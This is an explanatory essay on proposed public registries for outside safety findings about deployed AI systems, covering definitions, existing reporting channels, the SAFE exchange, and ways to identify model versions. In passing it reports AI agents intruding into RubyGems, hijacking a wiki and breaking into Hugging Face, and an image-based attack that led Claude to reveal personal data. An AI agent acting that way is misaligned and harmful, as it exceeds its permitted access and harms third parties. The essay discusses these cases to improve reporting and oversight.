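# Public registries of third-party safety findings about deployed AI systems

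## What a public registry of outside safety findings would be

A public registry of third-party safety findings is a proposed database where people outside an AI company would record safety problems they had found in a system the public already uses. Each record would stay on public view beside the system's name. Older fields have similar systems. In software security, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public scheme that gives each known vulnerability an identifier, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medical devices. AI has no standard place for such reports. According to *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), someone who finds a problem usually either emails the developer, after which nobody else hears of it, or posts it on social media.

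In a hypothetical case, an outside tester asks a deployed assistant for medicine doses 60 times. Twelve of the answers would be dangerous to follow.

### Findings, flaws and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026), a paper that also introduces a tool for reporting AI problems, defines the terms "flaw", "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability". A fifth term, "finding", refers to what a registry would hold.

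| Term | Meaning | In the invented dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A documented claim, with evidence, that an AI system behaves unsafely or that someone can make it do so | The tester's write-up of 60 questions and 12 dangerous answers |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | The assistant's tendency to give dangerous doses |
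| Incident | A real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A user takes one of those doses and falls ill |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (safety engineers' usual word) | The same tendency, as a safety engineer would describe it |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (security professionals' usual word, for software threats) | A trick of wording that lets an attacker bring out dangerous doses on purpose |

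A registry stores findings, which are claims that a system has a flaw, and these claims can be wrong. For example, a tester who reports an unsafe drug dose may have misread a dosing table, or asked about a drug whose safe range depends on the patient's weight. An entry in the registry therefore doesn't establish that the flaw exists.

Longpre and colleagues treat "flaw" as the broadest of the four terms because it requires neither a malicious user nor any harm so far. The policy in question can also be implicit, so an assistant can have a flaw without breaking any rule its developer wrote down. This is convenient for medicine doses but awkward elsewhere, because someone has to decide what the unwritten policy is, and Longpre and colleagues concede that this choice is normative. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) repeats their wording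 almost exactly and adds that a flaw does not depend on malicious intent or related harm.

The term "incident" is less clear than it seems. A policy violation is enough to count as one, so on a literal reading, a dangerous answer that the deployed assistant gave to a tester might qualify even though nobody was hurt.

Other groups define these categories differently. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, calls a problem a "security vulnerability" only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, can be exploited by malicious actors for concrete, near-term harm, and has a feasible technical fix. It classifies most problems with how models behave as "behavioral flaws" instead. The dosing problem would probably be a behavioral flaw, since it involves no attacker and may have no specific fix. The label matters because Transluce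 generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public.

### Who counts as an outsider

A third party is a person or body that neither built the system nor was paid by the developer to vouch for it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a post by Longpre and Appel, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence, with grey areas throughout. A developer's own staff do first-party evaluation, contractors do second-party evaluation, and researchers with no contractual relationship do third-party evaluation. The post summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors.

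Audits need separate treatment because "third party" can have a broader meaning there. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check a developer's safety claims using deep access to non-public material such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. They call these auditors third parties. But the developer grants this access, typically under a private contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of such work. An auditor commissioned by the developer is therefore not a third party in the narrower sense.

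The dosing tester needs access only to the product. That access is enough to show that the assistant gives dangerous doses, but not why it does or whether the developer already knew. Brundage and colleagues write that outside information is often misleading and may not reveal major hidden risks.

### Four properties

In a public registry of outside safety findings, outsiders can write entries and anyone can read them. Each entry names a particular deployed system, and nobody can change an entry silently.

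If any one of these were missing, the dosing finding would be lost in a different way. If only the developer could write entries, the finding would be recorded only if the developer chose to publish it. If only regulators could read them, a hospital choosing an assistant for its patients would never see it. If entries could be edited without a trace, pressure from the company's lawyers could get the count of dangerous answers changed from 12 to two, or a tester seeking attention could raise it to 30, and later readers could not tell. If the entry recorded only that chatbots give bad dosing advice, developers would not have to answer it and buyers could not act on it.

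The rule against silent change still allows corrections. An append-only record accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter or delete old ones. A tester who later decides that some of the 12 answers were safe records that in a new entry, and both entries stay visible.

### What it is not

The phrase "AI registry" more often refers to something else, a register that developers fill in about their own models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments keep such databases for the most capable models. Developers would have to file before deployment, on pain of a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover. An entry would give:

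- the model's size and a high-level description of its architecture
- the computing power and data that went into training it
- the security standards protecting it
- the results of the developer's own evaluations

Twice a year the developer would confirm the entry or update it.

Outsiders cannot add entries to a register like that. Its purpose is to inform governments, and McKernon and colleagues want it to be "pragmatically confidential". China already has a similar register. A regulatory review, also titled *AI Model Registries*, describes rules announced in 2021 under which providers of algorithms that can shape public opinion must report basic data about themselves and their systems. China later extended this requirement to generative AI.

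A register filled in by developers could still help, because outsiders could link their findings to models on an official list. The FDA keeps both kinds of collection for medical devices. According to McKernon and colleagues, companies list their devices with the agency, while a separate system called MAUDE collects reports of adverse events from health professionals, consumers and manufacturers.

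Leaderboards also differ from a registry in that they rank systems on tests the operator picked. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a leaderboard called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model is processing. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anyone choosing between those two models would want to know that. But Gray Swan controls the findings, and an outsider who tests a model with 60 questions about medicine doses has no obvious way to add the results.

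An incident list compiled from news reports covers harm that has already happened and that a journalist noticed. An AI system that recommends a dangerous dose rarely makes the news before someone takes it. In practice, incident lists and registries of safety findings overlap, since Longpre and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, also accepts hazards and vulnerabilities.

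### Whether one exists

A short search of the web, news and research papers on 4 December 2026 found no live registry with all four properties, though some projects came close. The tool that Longpre and colleagues built helps people write and send reports but doesn't store them centrally. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit records for AI, mentions SIGIL, a registry that uses a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) to bind audits to "skills", the add-on files that a language model loads. But a skill file is only a component, and the dosing tester's complaint is about a whole assistant.

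The closest legislation to such a registry is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which three members introduced on 18 June. Under the substitute text, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one, and accept voluntary reports. The text leaves the timing of public disclosure to norms that the programme would help develop, and it does not prohibit altering entries.

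The search found no such registry, but it can't rule one out because it did not cover several serious candidates: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the model pages on the hosting site Hugging Face, CVE itself, and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

### The argument for building one

The case for a registry rests on six premises.

1. Outsiders find problems that developers have missed or have not published.
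2. Present channels do not carry those findings to the other people who need them.
3. An outsider can tie a finding to a definite system, and a registry can keep the record intact.
4. People would file sound findings.
5. Readers would see the findings and act on them.
6. The gains would exceed the harm that false or dangerous entries do.

The argument needs all six. If existing channels already reach everyone who matters, a registry duplicates them. If the developer has replaced the assistant by the time a hospital looks it up, the dosing record describes a product that no longer exists. If hospitals never look, an accurate, permanent record does no more good than a private email to the developer would have done.

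Long arguments like this one are easy to overrate because each step sounds plausible alone. If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The real premises are not independent, and most are matters of degree (some people would file sound findings, some readers would act), so the figure only illustrates how small doubts about each step can add up.

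Two of the premises also conflict. If a registry requires little evidence, it will attract more filings, including more false ones. Requiring a lot of evidence will keep out bad entries but also some good ones, perhaps including those from the dosing tester, who has transcripts but no laboratory. It is not obvious that any standard of evidence would satisfy both premises well.

We can check whether outsiders find safety problems now and whether news of them spreads. But nobody has found a registry of this kind in operation, so predictions about how people would file and read reports have to rely mostly on analogies with software and consumer products.

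### Whether outsiders find what developers miss or withhold

There are good general reasons to expect this. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. Outsiders bring different expertise and approaches. A hospital pharmacist, for example, knows dosing pitfalls that a developer's test team may not. Stanford HAI adds that many flaws come to light only once millions of people are using a system. Longpre and Appel say that many researchers who find flaws never report them, or tell only one of the affected developers. If so, the public record understates what outsiders know.

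These judgments come from people who want better reporting, however, and include no count. Stanford HAI says in-house teams and pre-approved contractors "have proved inadequate" to identify the range of real-world risks, but it does not compare what the two groups found.

Events in 2026 give firmer support. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) only after third parties reported them publicly, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story from September. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In another episode, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, Reuters reported. The company later said the wiki activity was not a security incident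 and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

The wiki case supports only half of the premise, because OpenAI knew about the problem and decided not to publish it. The premise also covers problems a company misses, since outsiders can't tell the two situations apart. On 16 September OpenAI said it would begin publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, and it released six, the earliest about a case from October 2025. The reports should narrow the gap, but OpenAI still chooses what to include, and it cautioned that the six reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

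The OpenAI episodes also differ from the dosing case. They were incidents that agents caused, and The Business Times does not identify those agents as products the public was using. El Colombiano's *Aquí podrá reportar los errores y daños causados por ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* mentions a closer parallel, in which a researcher used AI-generated images in April to induce Anthropic's chatbot Claude to reveal personal information.

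Brundage and colleagues cite a different group, government testers in Britain and the United States whom developers gave access before release. Those testers identified safety issues that the developers then fixed. Their success shows that outside testers help, but it is weaker evidence of what a stranger with an ordinary account can find, because they were invited and the systems were not yet public. None of these sources measures what share of flaws outsiders find first. The premise doesn't depend on that number. It requires only a steady supply of findings worth recording, which the 2026 cases make likely, though they don't show how large that supply would be.

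## How outside findings travel now

The case for a registry also depends on existing channels falling short. An outsider can already write to the developer, go to a coordinator (a neutral body that passes a report to every developer affected), add an entry to a public database, or post the finding online. Some laws also require developers to report incidents to governments. A group of technology companies has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), where companies would report incidents in confidence.

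Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems while building FLARE-AI, their tool for writing and sending reports. Most of the table comes from their survey. They looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

| Channel | Who can file | Who sees the report | Does it stay public? | Does it reach other affected developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's form or bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports) | Usually anyone, though some bounties are by invitation | The developer, and sometimes the company that runs the form | Seldom, on the evidence so far | Seldom, on the evidence so far |
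| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | CERT/CC and the developers affected | Yes, once CERT/CC publishes a note | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Anyone | Yes | Only if they look |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Anyone | Anyone | Yes | Only if they look |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Anyone | MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, and organisations it shares with | No route to publication | Possibly |
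| OECD reporting framework and incident monitor | No open form | Governments that use the framework; anyone can read the monitor | The monitor does | The framework provides for sharing |
| SAFE (proposed) | Participating organisations | SAFE and the organisations affected | A preliminary report, when appropriate | Through warnings and general advice |
| Report required by law | Mainly developers | A government body | Mostly not | Not directly |
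| Paper, blog or social media post | Anyone | Whoever comes across it | Until the author or the website removes it | Only if they notice it |

### Rules and practice

Longpre and colleagues counted nine systems with some route to making a report public, eight with a process for sharing reports between organisations, and three that accept anonymous reports. These counts are based on each system's rules. Programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have processes for both publishing and sharing reports, yet the survey found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors. Companies could be warning each other privately, which a survey of forms wouldn't detect, but those warnings wouldn't reach hospitals or other testers.

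Six of the 12 systems both publish reports and share them with the developers affected. Three of the six belong to developers, and a fourth, the OECD's, is a framework without an open form. CERT/CC and 0DIN, a bounty platform for AI flaws run under Mozilla, are therefore the only independent places where an outsider could file a single report and expect both. The AI Incident Database, AVID and AIAAIC (a similar repository of AI incidents and controversies) all publish reports, but the survey found no process at any of them for sharing reports with the developers affected.

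The forms range from seven fields, at OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, at MITRE ATLAS. Length alone is a poor guide to effort, since ATLAS requires only 15 of its 53 fields, while CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires 18 to 20. Recipients can assess a detailed report more quickly, but fewer people will finish a form that asks for one.

### Writing to the developer

Only the developer can repair the model, so it is the natural first place to report a problem, but the right channel can be hard to find. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied. OpenAI has one form for security vulnerabilities, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and another for content that breaks its policies. Google lists four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its reward programme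 and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

Current reporting channels work against people whose findings concern how a model behaves. Bounties mostly cover conventional security holes, and many exclude bias, misinformation and harmful content. Anthropic launched a bounty for model safety in 2024, but outsiders needed an invitation. Someone with a behavioural finding may therefore have to use a general form, such as OpenAI's for reporting content. According to the survey, that form does not allow anonymity and has no route to publication or process for sharing.

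Many flaws also affect several companies at once, because a trick that works on one model will often work on another. Researchers who found such flaws asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A volunteer might reasonably report the flaw to one organisation and skip the rest.

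### Coordinators, databases and posts

In software security, coordinators handle much of this work. Someone reports a vulnerability to CERT/CC, which contacts the affected vendors and publishes vulnerability notes. AI researchers know this route less well than software specialists do. CERT/CC's form also covers only vulnerabilities, so a trick for extracting private data from an assistant would fit, but dangerous dosing advice that nobody tried to provoke might not. The process also depends on people being able to tell whether a product still has the flaw. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer one time in five, as in the dosing case, it is hard to say how rare the answer must become before the flaw counts as fixed.

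The databases vary in what they collect. The AI Incident Database mostly gathers events covered in the news. AVID takes cases that users submit about security, ethics or performance, so it is the closest fit for the dosing finding. MITRE ATLAS concentrates on deliberate attacks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It has separately drafted a common reporting framework, which the Netherlands and some other countries use to share information internally.

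Anyone can publish a finding in a paper, blog or social media post without approval. The developer, its competitors, the public and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can all see it on the same day. Longpre and colleagues think so many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) end up on social media partly because official channels are hard to find. Organisations that receive reports told them it helps to know whether a flaw is already public, because public flaws are more urgent. Only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

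### Reports the law requires

Legal duties to report fall mainly on companies and mostly concern serious harm rather than flaws. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 will require providers of those systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a separate commitment to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

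California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act requires reports to the state within 72 hours. These are the laws' original terms, and legislators may have amended them since.

SB 53 also tells California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Outsiders can't look up what others have filed, because the law exempts those reports from public-records requests and the office publishes only an anonymised summary each year. The dosing tester probably couldn't use this route, since the law's definition of a critical safety incident is aimed at catastrophic risks and loss of control over a model. Article 73 would not obviously apply either, because the tester has 12 dangerous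 answers but no injured patient.

### The dosing finding in three channels

Suppose that a second company's assistant makes the same dosing mistakes as the one the tester examined.

If the tester writes to the first developer, that developer's staff learn of the problem and may fix it. The second developer does not learn of it unless the first passes it on or the tester writes again. A hospital choosing between the two assistants will not find the report. Another tester will not find it either, and may spend a week rediscovering the problem.

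If the tester submits the finding to AVID, anyone can read the entry. The hospital's pharmacist could find it if she knew to search there. But neither developer would necessarily get a notice, so both assistants could go on giving the same advice for months after the entry was published.

The reach of a social media post depends on who shares it. Both developers could hear of it within hours if a well-known doctor shares it, but only the tester's followers learn of it if nobody does. A pharmacist who looks up the assistant a year later is unlikely to find the post, which the tester may have deleted by then.

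A conscientious tester could use all three channels but would have to write up the finding three times. Even then, no record would connect the post, the AVID entry and the developer's eventual fix.

### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to spare people the repeated form-filling. Its eight steps begin with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI ends the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime even when it is evidence. The other two answers determine which questions come next and whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The dosing tester would answer no to all three questions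 and presumably get the hazard form.

The reporter must then complete six core fields and can complete up to 30. The core fields cover the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, its likely effects, a description and a time. The reporter can also add steps for reproducing the problem, statistics and supporting files. FLARE-AI displays the developer's usage policies so that the reporter can cite any rule the system has broken.

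The result is a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information in a standard way so that other organisations' software can read it. FLARE-AI can convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and others expect. In the last step, the tester chooses recipients from a list that depends on the earlier answers. For example, naming a model adds its developer to the list. The design allows developers to see full technical details and incident databases to see only public information. FLARE-AI doesn't produce filings for regulators.

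Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and six came from incident databases and similar collections. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The main disagreement was between people who write reports, who wanted a short form, and people who receive them, who wanted detail. The six core fields and the longer optional path are a compromise. Security researchers also warned that near-copies of one report, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system, and a public registry would have the same problem.

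FLARE-AI has no central store because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Without one, the reporter controls who learns of the finding. In 2025, Longpre and Appel called for a central organisation to sort reports and coordinate responses to them. FLARE-AI provides some of the coordination but leaves record-keeping to whoever receives the file. Each file has its own identifier, so a public registry could add it with little extra work. But nobody else can look up the finding until a recipient publishes it.

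FLARE-AI became available as a live demonstration on 1 July 2026. The research paper describes sending reports automatically to recipients chosen from dozens of options, but Zhu and colleagues said at the launch that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the demonstration produced a file and a list of places to send it. They gave no figure for reports filed. Longpre and colleagues leave to later research whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps developers respond faster. There is good evidence that the present forms are a nuisance, but no evidence yet that a better form gets more flaws fixed.

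### Confidential reports between companies

SAFE, by contrast, would collect companies' reports about their own failures. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft proposal for comment on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote it with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia announced in July, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies usually investigate such incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. Under SAFE, they would report incidents and near misses in confidence to an exchange, which would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

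Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes the best argument for confidentiality, which concerns near misses, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. A break-in by an AI agent may make the news, but when an agent tests a boundary and fails, nobody outside the company hears about it, although other companies running similar agents would learn a lot from it. Often there is no software patch to issue and no CVE identifier to assign, so the usual process for handling vulnerabilities does not apply. Outside testers cannot report these near misses either, because the evidence is in the company's own logs.

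NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1970s, roughly two million of them according to the security company Mitiga. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a response to the SAFE proposal, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, describes filing one after he flew through a corner of controlled airspace. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing came of the mistake, but it could have been serious on a busier day.

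Accascina filed because his report went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a comparison of the two schemes, the immunity requires filing within 10 days and excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. If his only option had been a public registry under his own name, he would have had good reason not to report.

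SAFE's draft rules are fairly demanding. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission or breaches confidential information. The same would apply if an agent kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. A company could not excuse itself by pointing out that the agent believed it was in a simulation. Members would also have to keep the evidence, including prompts and records of the agent's actions. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines from the draft:

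- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The draft lacks the immunity that helped persuade Accascina to file. Axios notes that it gives companies no formal legal protection if they disclose damaging details, and that the alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied to Accascina that lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after the summer's break-ins. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if nobody reports it, while the public knew nothing of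 the AI incidents until the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina agreed but said SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

SAFE was still at the comment stage in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. On 1 December Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of model-testing tools it developed with Microsoft and alliance partners. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the release, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), does not mention SAFE. Few of the companies with the most to report have joined the alliance. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although the alliance listed more than 100 companies and the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more.

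A confidential exchange also keeps its findings from everyone outside it. SAFE compares poorly on this point with aviation's ASRS, which conceals who filed a report but lets any pilot read its database and safety bulletins. The SAFE draft does provide for some publication, including preliminary reports and reusable tests, but with exceptions that a cautious company could interpret too broadly. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default. Any exception would be narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited, and the company involved would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

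The draft would let independent researchers take part, which might weaken the objection. But if they had to pass the same vetting as the alliance's corporate members, a tester with an ordinary account and 60 transcripts would wait a long time to join. Public lessons would also not be enough for a hospital, because a pharmacist needs to know which assistant gave dangerous doses, and general advice about how agents fail doesn't include that.

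SAFE and a public registry would therefore collect largely different things. Companies can report near misses that outsiders cannot observe, while outsiders can document how a product behaves. SAFE would not cover the dosing finding anyway, because the assistant did not break into or leak anything.

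## Tying a finding to a particular AI system

A pharmacist who finds the dosing record still has to work out whether it describes the assistant her hospital is about to buy, and she often can't do that from the name alone. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they offer each model through many products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, and has modes such as extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before answering. People use it on a website, through an application programming interface (API) that other software can call, or inside products such as the coding tool Cursor.

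The company that runs a deployed assistant usually supplements the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and filters that block some questions or answers. One line in a system prompt could stop an app from discussing drug doses, while another app built on the same model kept giving dangerous answers. The company can also replace the model, the prompt or the filters overnight without changing the assistant's name.

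In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 published test results and noted that a single model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", depending on the source. They built a table of aliases so that a search under one name finds the rest. A safety registry would need a similar table, but it would also have to keep the original labels because they can show which version was tested. The "0613" marks a version from 13 June 2023, and a finding about that version may not hold for whatever OpenAI was serving as GPT-4 six months later.

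### What the record has to specify

Longpre and colleagues report that to repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, version, access channel and location. They need the location because local laws differ. The settings and date also matter. How much of this an outsider can observe depends on whether the model has open weights, meaning that the developer lets anyone download its numerical parameters.

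| Field | Open-weight model on the tester's own computer | Hosted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tester has the files | The name on the screen or in the API's reply, if the company gives one |
| Version | A hash of the files | The developer's label, which may cover several versions |
| Access route | The tester's own software | The tester knows which app or API it was, but rarely the prompt and filters behind it |
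| Settings, such as reasoning mode and randomness | All visible | Partly visible through an API, mostly hidden in an app |
| Date | Known, but less important once there is a hash | Known, and often the best clue to the version |
| Place | Known, and seldom important | Known, though the company may not say what it changes by country |

Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, or leave other details to a free-text box. Adding more fields may not help much, since people often omit such details when they publish ordinary test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and public collection for AI test results. In 98% of the results gathered, the platform that ran the model was missing or marked unknown. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined lacked at least one setting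 needed to repeat the test, usually the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

Where developers and outsiders had both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings on average, and the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them. Some of these gaps come from carelessness, but a person using an ordinary app cannot report a temperature that the app never displays. A registry could sensibly require the name as displayed, the access route, the date and the country, all of which the dosing tester knows, and accept "unknown" for the rest. Writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving a blank because it shows the next tester what to find out.

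### What a hash can and cannot settle

For open weights, hashes solve the version problem well. Anyone who downloads the files can compute their hash, and two people who get the same hash have the same files, whatever name they are listed under. If the developer later uploads a different model under the old name, its hash will be different.

Identical model files can still behave differently depending on the software that runs them. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford test suite, and compared the results with the official ones answer by answer. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the local copy produced real answers with low scores. Batzner and colleagues attributed this to how the model had been served, so recording the empty answers as a flaw in Pythia would have blamed the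 model for a fault in the software running it.

The testing software can also distort results. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because different programs ran the test. A finding that identifies a model by its hash therefore also needs to include the access route and settings, even when the tester has the weights.

Outsiders never have a hosted assistant's files, so they depend on the developer's label. Under one proposal, developers would publish an identity hash for each snapshot they deploy, as part of the model's ID. A precedent in the software industry is reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile a program from its source code and check that they get exactly the file the company distributes. The dosing tester would copy the assistant's hash into the record, and the pharmacist would compare it with the current one. If the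 two matched, the finding would be about the system she was using.

A hash of the weights alone won't change when the company edits the system prompt or adds a dosing filter, though these are among the quickest ways to deal with the dosing flaw. Separate hashes for the weights, the prompt and the filters would show which part had changed without revealing its contents.

A developer could also publish the hash of one system and serve another. To guard against this, the proposal would have developers run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which makes it possible to replay a test. They would run their own published safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that can attest to the software it ran. They would also deposit an identical copy of the model, to be released under conditions fixed in advance, such as when public models have overtaken it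 on every risk that developers track. After the release, anyone could recompute the hash and replay the old transcripts. Until then, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show without disclosing the weights that the model with the published hash produced a particular answer.

Release could come years after the hospital has made its choice. The prospect of release might still deter a company from lying about its hashes, but the pharmacist would have to trust the company until then.

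A system's hash also changes with any small edit. A company that adjusts a filter every week would produce about 50 new hashes a year, most of which would match no findings. If the registry showed only exact matches, a developer could clear its page of findings by making a trivial change. The registry should also show earlier findings under the same product name, with their dates and hashes, so that readers can see when nobody has retested the current snapshot.

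### Detecting a change from the outside

If the developer provides no hash, outsiders can look for changes in the system's answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version followed instructions to reason step by step less often. These versions were known to differ because OpenAI had given them separate dated names, and an unannounced change is harder to detect.

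Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a statistical problem in *Model Equality Testing*. They put the same prompts to a hosted copy of a model and to a reference copy, several times each because the answers vary, and asked whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their best test uses a measure of how alike two pieces of text are:

difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

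If the two copies behave identically, answers from different sets resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a range of deliberate alterations at a median rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

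Meta's public weights made that comparison possible. A closed assistant has no public reference copy, so its current answers can only be compared with earlier ones that somebody saved. The dosing tester could ask a few dozen unrelated control questions in March, several times each, and attach the answers to the record. Anyone could then ask the same questions in June and compare the answers.

This would detect some changes better than others. A new model would probably alter many of the answers, but a filter that acts only on medical questions wouldn't affect the answers to unrelated control questions. False alarms are also likely. For example, if the system prompt includes today's date, some answers may change even though nothing of interest has changed. Even when the method detects a real change, it can't identify which part of the system changed.

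### Twelve in March, three in June

Suppose the tester found the 12 dangerous answers out of 60 in March, asks 60 questions again in June under the same product name, and gets three. The observed rate has fallen from 20% to 5%. Both figures come from small samples, so the record should give a range for each. The Wilson interval is a standard choice. For a proportion p out of n answers, it runs between

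(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 12% to 32% for March and 2% to 14% for June.

The assistant probably did get safer on questions like these, although the ranges overlap slightly, which people often take to mean that there may have been no change. If the true rate had been the same in both months, a gap at least this large would turn up only about one time in 40, by Fisher's exact test. The tester can't estimate the size of the fall at all precisely, because its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points.

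These calculations assume that each question is drawn independently from the kind users ask. If the tester's 60 questions were six questions about different drugs, each worded 10 ways, the uncertainty would be greater than calculated. Repeating exactly the same questions in June could also mislead, because the developer may have seen the March transcripts and corrected those particular answers. The June test should therefore include new questions about other drugs.

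The registry can fairly report that, on the stated dates and through the stated app, the assistant gave 12 dangerous answers out of 60 in the first test and three out of 60 in the second, and that chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. These results don't establish that the developer fixed the flaw. The improvement might have come from a new model, a filter or an edited prompt, or the company might have sent the tester's account to a different version as part of an experiment. If the developer writes that it added a dosing filter in May, the record should include that statement under the developer's name, beside the tester's figures.

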